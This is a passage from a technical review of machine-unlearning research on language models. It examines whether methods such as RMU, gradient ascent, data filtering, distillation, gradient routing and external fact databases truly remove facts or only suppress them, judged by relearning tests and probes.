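on the group left out of retraining. Giving the original model the same retraining prevents a better grasp of the question format from counting as recovery. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retained material.

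The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, which gives about 25% accuracy on questions with four options. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had regained about 83% of the original's lead over guessing. Deeb and Roger also chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best accuracy on the test group, which probably raised the scores a little. Neither problem changes the conclusion that most of the information had survived.

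The need to protect other abilities does not explain why retraining recovers the dates. Retraining still brought back most of them when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and it often did so for models unlearned with no retain term.

Retraining might have taught the model something that helped it guess the remaining facts. To check this, the researchers took a model that had never learned the invented birth years and retrained it on four of the five groups. Its accuracy on the fifth reached at most 31.2%, little better than guessing. But the dates of real events are more closely related than random birthdays, so someone who learns the years of several battles can guess the year of another battle in the same war. Such guesses could account for part of the recovery, but hardly for nearly all of it. A closer control would retrain a model on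 some events from after its training data ended, whose dates it has not stored, and measure how much its accuracy rises on other such events.

The researchers also checked that the test can detect facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model the invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years but was still 82% on the others. The weights that held the facts had not changed, and retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

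A failure to recover facts would be weaker evidence, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be split into independent parts.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from finetuning

For the invented birth years, RMU still left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, this is close to the 31.2% accuracy of the model that never learned the facts, so by this test the two methods nearly removed them.

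Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. They tried only one set of finetuned facts, so the difference might also depend on the kind of fact. If they are right, studies that train a model on facts about fictitious people and then unlearn those facts will overestimate how well the same methods work on ordinary knowledge. Tests of localised unlearning that use planted facts would have the same problem.

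Probes give some independent support for a difference between what a model memorises in pretraining and what it memorises in finetuning. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes on Pythia-70M to distinguish passages it had memorised in pretraining from paraphrases it had not. When they finetuned the model to memorise a new string, the probes failed to recognise it as memorised, scoring 0.500 at nearly every layer. This shows that, in one very small model, linear probes trained on one kind of memory can fail to detect the other, but it doesn't show which kind is easier to erase.

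### Recovery from unrelated text

Retraining an unlearned model on unrelated text can bring the removed information back. Doshi and Stickland tried to remove biology knowledge from two models, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. They then trained the unlearned models on general web pages and tested them on multiple-choice biology questions. LLMU is an unlearning method based on gradient ascent.

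| Model and method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |

Scores after unlearning were well below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often chose none of the options. When Llama did answer after LLMU, it was right 57% of the time, so much of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer.

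The table shows results after 1,000 training steps, but in most cases 100 were enough. Training on miscellaneous web pages for 100 steps could hardly teach a model enough biology to answer about 70% of questions on topics from anatomy to virology, so most of the information must already have been in the model. However, some of the pages must have mentioned biology, and the study had no comparison model that had never learned the subject.

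### When similar wording brings an answer back

The retraining questions in these experiments often look like the test questions, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this resemblance may matter more than a shared subject. They first re-examined a benchmark in which text about the unlearned subject had restored the most information. The model had been trained once on each set of retraining text, so larger sets produced more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each set and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of text about the unlearned subject disappeared. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. However, the score measured overlap with the original model's wording, so part of the increase could come from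 restored phrasing rather than restored facts.

Their main experiment used a version of Llama-2-7b-chat finetuned on facts about 200 fictitious authors. They unlearned ten of the authors, retrained the model on one of two sets of questions, and tested whether it could give the ten authors' full names. The first set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the names of different authors, in wording like that of the test questions. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored no names, while a few updates on the second set restored them.

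The first set contained the missing names. It stated, for example, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, while the test asked for the name of the author born there on a certain date. The model still didn't give the name, perhaps because the training sentence went from name to birthplace and the question went from birthplace to name, as in the reversal curse. The second set contained none of the missing names, so the names the model recovered after training on it must have come from the weights.

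Yoon and colleagues attribute the recovery of unlearned names to repeated wording in the forget set. Its answers began with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author is", and gradient ascent raised the loss on these words more than on the names. Retraining on similar sentences made the opening words likely again, and the model then produced the names.

Similar wording explains how the facts returned, but it gives no reason to think that they had been removed. It could also mislead a relearning test if the retraining questions improved the model's guesses by teaching it what a typical answer looks like. A model that never saw the facts would then improve as much when retrained on the same questions. The finding also makes a failed recovery weaker evidence of removal, since the fact may have stayed hidden only because the retraining text was worded differently.

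The researchers used their explanation to improve unlearning by having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set. This cut the questions' similarity to the second retraining set from 0.45 to 0.22, where 1 means identical. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining no longer brought any names back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an overlap score of 0.41 on the retained authors, compared with 0.10 after ordinary gradient ascent. But the retraining set kept its old wording, so it resembled the text used for unlearning less than before. Retraining with questions as varied as the paraphrases would be a harder test. The model had also learned the facts about these authors through finetuning, and gradient ascent seems to erase such facts more easily.

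Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to decline the questions were far more vulnerable to retraining on similarly worded text than models trained with the other methods.

### Methods that aim at deeper erasure

Researchers have reported lower recovery with later methods, though on tests that differ from Deeb and Roger's. Guo and colleagues, for example, measured recovery of about 20% after changing the layers that look up an athlete's sport. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) aim to weaken everything a model associates with a person.

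Their method collects internal vectors from prompts about the person and from prompts about other people. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the person. A temporary module then reduces a vector's component along this direction, but only when that component is unusually large. Finally, the researchers train a LoRA adapter so that the model behaves as if the module were still there. This training rewards the altered answers over the original ones and penalises the words in the person's name.

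They tested Llama-3.1-8B with indirect questions, including descriptions that omitted the person's name, questions in other languages and conversations over several turns. Its answers contained information about the people targeted for unlearning in 63.9% of cases before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. With each of four other methods, the figure after unlearning was between 54% and 75%.

The researchers also measured how much probability each model gave to words associated with the person in the first ten steps of its output. In the 8B Llama model, this probability fell to about 5% of its original level. In a 3B Llama model it tripled, although that model never mentioned the person's name. In an 8B Qwen model it rose elevenfold. Counting only mentions of the name would have missed both failures.

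Mahmood and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the representation is weaker, not as a guarantee of deletion. Even that may overstate the change to the weights, because detaching the adapter restores the old model, much as deleting an added entry does with GRACE. If a developer merges the adapter into the weights, a lower score on indirect questions doesn't show how easily further training could undo the change.

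### Restoring features in an unlearned model

Internal vectors could show what unlearning leaves behind without any retraining. Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried this with image classifiers. They finetuned a pretrained model to recognise ten kinds of object and unlearned one of them, such as birds. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active mainly for birds. For each feature, they replaced the unlearned model's value with

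$$\hat h = h_{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

and let the remaining layers classify the image.

Most of the 12 methods failed this test. For example, after training on random labels, the model recognised no birds, but restoring the features at a middle layer raised its accuracy to 100%. With a method that resets whole layers, accuracy stayed at 0%.

The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress the class, but the experiment restores values taken from the original model, at up to ten times the difference in strength, so it may put the information back instead of finding it. A model retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without any bird pictures also reached 99.6% after restoration. The researchers plausibly attribute this to features left over from pretraining, which used a huge and varied collection of images. This also means that their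 retrained model was not a true control. A classifier never trained on birds, even in pretraining, would show how much of the restored accuracy comes from the inserted values. The layer reset, too, might pass the test only because the new layers can't use the inserted features.

### What a probe finds after unlearning

Rupa and Andy looked for traces that a secret leaves in language models after it is edited out. In their first experiment, they trained a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters until it recited one secret sentence with certainty, then edited it to make that sentence very improbable. Training on the secret again brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. Throughout the experiment, a probe distinguished the secret from a control sentence with perfect accuracy.

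Both results are weaker than they sound. The retraining data contained the secret, and a model this small might learn one short string in a few steps without having seen it before. The researchers list no step count for a model that had never seen the secret. They list two steps for the unedited model, which could already recite it, so differences of a step or two mean little. When they trained the edited model on other text, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

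The probe had only one memorised sentence to learn from, so it could succeed by recognising the tokens. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that such a probe can't fail. When they repeated the experiment with eight secrets, each in its own model, the probe scored 1.000 even for the four secrets that unlearning had not suppressed.

A second experiment avoids this problem by putting nine secrets in one model. The researchers trained the probe on eight and tested it on the ninth, so it had to find something that memorised sentences have in common. MEMIT reduced the probability of the secrets from 98% to less than 0.01%, and the probe still identified them perfectly. For comparison, they trained another model on the same opening words followed by new random text each time, so it had nothing to memorise. The probe's best score on this clean model was 0.661, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained to imitate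 the clean model stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it.

This comparison is good evidence that some trace survives, but the trace may not be the secret itself. The probe detects whether the model memorised a continuation, and a model could lose the continuation but keep a sign that it had once memorised it. When the researchers removed the direction that the probe was reading at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model still recited its memorised passages almost as well as before. The probe therefore reads something largely separate from what produces the text.

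They also compared unlearning methods on passages that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining, such as software licences. Suppression is the fall in the passages' log-probability per token. Retained ability is how well the model still predicts other text, where 100% means as well as before unlearning.

| Method | Suppression | Retained ability | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 100% | 0.929 |
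| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| Refusal training | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |

The probe's score hardly changed, even when gradient ascent had practically destroyed the model. But the experiment used only seven passages, and with so few, a probe can score well by luck. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best score from several layers, one shuffle in twenty reached 0.929 or more. In another control, a Pythia model with random weights showed more than half of the trained model's average difference between memorised and other passages, although the difference faded in the later layers, where it remained in the trained model.

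Low probe accuracy can also mislead. Rupa and Andy trained a model to stop the probe from distinguishing memorised passages from others. A new probe then misclassified every passage. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so the information was still there. Only accuracy near chance suggests that a probe finds no such information.

### Looking for the shape of known facts

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for suppressed knowledge without training a probe. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace the identifying names with others, and subtract the internal vector for the second version from the vector for the first:

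$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

The subtraction should cancel what the two versions share, such as grammar, and leave what the model associates with the subject. The researchers expected these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and in widely varying directions if it doesn't.

In ten models, the differences were consistently more aligned for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 questions about fictitious authors. Knowledge may not be the only reason, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world and repeat many of the same names, while the other dataset has only 20 questions about each author. Repeatedly replacing the same few names could produce similar differences even in a model with no knowledge of them. A hundred questions about a single invented person would test this.

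The researchers then unlearned three subjects in three models with five methods and compared the scatter of the differences with how easily they could recover information. The correlations were moderate, about 0.5 in magnitude, and their direction depended on the recovery method. More scatter went with less recovery when the researchers put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when they altered the model's internal vectors.

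Peleg and colleagues chose fictitious authors because they had no model they could be sure lacked knowledge of Harry Potter. They needed such a model to see what these differences look like when the knowledge is absent.

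## How models can be built so that facts can be taken out

Unlearning has to change weights that already hold a fact, and the developer usually doesn't know which weights those are. A developer can avoid this problem by controlling what enters the weights during training, or by training new weights to imitate a model that no longer gives the answer. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from fairly small models, and from removing whole subjects or languages instead of single facts.

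### Filtering the training data

If no training text states or implies that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California, the model has nothing to learn that fact from. A model trained on such perfectly filtered text is the comparison model in the definition of removal.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data to keep out certain biological knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8–9% of the total. A weaker version added a classifier that let nearly half of the flagged documents back in during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered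 data.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected after pretraining by existing methods. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back. Training on the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal vectors when it reads unwanted text.

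Three hundred million tokens is a small amount of text compared with what is used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text on a specialised subject may be harder to obtain than the computing power. But this scarcity protects a rare subject much better than it protects a landmark's location, which anyone can look up.

The researchers also tried adding false documents about the subject to the filtered training data. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the models' scores on tests of the knowledge they were supposed to lack. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

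A filtered model can still use a fact that appears in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the model was both trained further and given the passage. By the definition used here, the fact is still absent from the weights, but a user with a search tool may not notice that it is missing.

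Filtering also has to catch every document that reveals the fact. A model could work out the bridge's state from one text that places it in San Francisco and another that places San Francisco in California. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but the bridge's location, though precise, is not rare in that data. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, or how to reliably identify what to filter at scale.

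Filtering does not necessarily become less effective as models get larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. However, labeling a protein as viral is probably easier than finding every sentence that implies a fact.

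Combining filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining can make a model even harder to teach than filtering alone does. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used this combination to suppress medical knowledge. To reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical text, the 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of such text as a model trained with filtering alone. Either the filter had left some medical knowledge behind, or the suppression made the model slower to learn the subject. In the second case, slow relearning in the relearning test would not prove that a fact is absent.

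### Distillation after unlearning

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). For a text $x$, the student minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The text may well contain "The Golden Gate Bridge is in California". But the student has to match the teacher's probabilities, not predict the word that actually comes next. If the teacher treats California as one plausible state among many, the student has no reason to prefer it. The teacher may still hold the fact in its weights, but the student starts from random weights and learns only from the outputs.

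In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's starting weights affect what it retains after being trained to imitate another model. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialised one to imitate the English-only model until their outputs nearly matched. When they trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. So two models can give almost the same answers even when one retains much more of what it was supposed to lose.

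In practice, a developer has no English-only model to imitate, so the researchers used unlearned models as teachers. The student models relearned the removed material much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In an experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, distillation gave less protection when the teacher was worse. The worse teacher, made with RMU, still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, while the better one solved 1.3% and 80%.

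The outputs could also reveal the fact. A student might copy the unusually low probability that gradient ascent gives "California", and someone could then identify the removed answer by comparing the probabilities of all 50 states. Lee and colleagues did not test for this, but their most successful teacher came from a method that spreads probability evenly over the possible tokens, which should reduce the problem.

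Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

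These figures come from tests on languages and arithmetic in small models. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of specialised knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by about 4.9% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining data.

### Confining information during training

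Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted information but controls which weights store it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model's forward computation unchanged and blocks part of the training signal on its way back through the network. For chosen text, only a reserved part of the model receives the full update, and the developer deletes that part after training.

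In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and, wherever "California" was the next word, let the training signal pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6–18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". The other states became aligned with it even though the researchers had restricted the training signal only for "California".

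Once the reserved part of the model contains useful features, the model also uses them on related text that nobody has labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Because these features already reduce the prediction error on that text, the other weights have less to learn from it. Absorption makes the method tolerant of missed labels, but it is a drawback when the goal is to remove a single fact. Deleting the California dimension would probably also affect the facts the model stores about Oregon.

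The researchers compared routing with filtering on children's stories, treating those that mentioned trees or forests as unwanted. When they left some of the unwanted stories unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did. When they labelled all of them, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe a later version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer and divide the training text into three groups. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights. They switch those weights off for text labelled as safe, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

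To measure the effect of missed labels, they trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. They asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss, and divided this by the number of Spanish tokens they had left unlabelled. In a model with 64 million parameters and 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the result was

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

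Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage from masking fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, while a sentence about the bridge looks much like any other English sentence. What a model learns from an unlabelled sentence about the bridge may therefore be less likely to end up in the reserved weights.

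They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much further training it needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

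Masking matched the stricter filter while letting the model learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its being slightly weaker, since its general loss was higher than with either filter. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that had been trained less and had the same general loss, the two relearned similarly in the later stages. With masking, reaching a given general loss took about 5–6% more compute than with ordinary training.

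One training run can produce two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. A developer could give the full version to trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for models trained with and without filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also aims to control who can use particular capabilities.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to larger models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It routes unwanted behaviours into modules added after pretraining, so it doesn't show whether routing can confine facts during pretraining at that size.

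### Keeping facts in a database

A model can also learn to look facts up in a database. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) build the database before pretraining and discourage the model from memorising its contents. Later work calls models trained this way limited memory language models. GRACE, by contrast, adds entries to a model that already holds the old facts.

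First, a language model marks the facts in the training text and copies them into a database of triples, 54.6 million in this case. During pretraining, the main model sees the lookups and the values they return, but the training loss leaves those values out:

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$M$ is the set of positions that hold retrieved values. Training does not directly reward the model for predicting "California" at those positions, only for requesting the right fact and using the result. The developer removes the fact by deleting its entry.

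Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on facts about fictitious authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers on those authors from the answers of a model never trained on them. The deletion did not reduce the model's other abilities, since it left the weights unchanged.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the triples with short passages of text, which the model finds using an internal vector as the query. Its larger database has about 2.2 billion entries. A well-known fact may appear in thousands of them, so if one entry is deleted, the model might just retrieve another copy.

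Both studies also switched the database off to see which facts remained in the weights. T-REx tests how well a model completes factual statements, and FactScore measures the share of correct claims in biographies the model writes.

| Study and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
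| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

Feldman and colleagues conclude from the drop between the last two columns that training moves factual knowledge out of the weights. Comparing with the ordinary models is a better test of removal. With the database off, the two T-REx scores were still 74% and 59% of the ordinary models' scores. On FactScore, one model scored close to its ordinary counterpart and the other scored higher than its own.

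Some of these answers must be guesses, because T-REx counts an answer as correct if the right word is among the first five the model writes, and many statements narrow the possibilities. But some facts probably enter the weights through sentences that the annotator missed or through related facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains. Neither study's main experiments include a relearning test, so it is unclear how easily further training could restore a deleted fact.

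### Choosing between the four

| Approach | Main cost | Resistance to relearning | When to choose the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Checking all the training text | Up to 300 million tokens at 6.9 billion parameters | Before training |
| Distillation | 60–80% of the compute for retraining | Close to filtering in small models, less clear in Gemma | After training |
| Confinement | Labels for part of the text and about 5–6% more compute | Equal to strict filtering at 254 million parameters | Before training |
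| Database | Marking facts throughout the text, and a lookup for each use | Not established | After training, if the facts are in the database |

The relearning results come from different subjects and models, so they can't be used to rank all four approaches. Shilov and colleagues compared masking directly with filtering, and Lee and colleagues compared distillation directly with filtering, but neither study compared masking with distillation. The compute each approach needs also depends on how often a developer has to remove something. Filtering takes little compute if the unwanted subject is known before training, but a new request means training the model again. Distillation can handle later requests, but each one needs another compute-intensive run unless the developer handles several together. With a database, each deletion takes almost no compute once the model exists. That would suit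 frequent requests about individual people, but only if the facts have stayed out of the weights.
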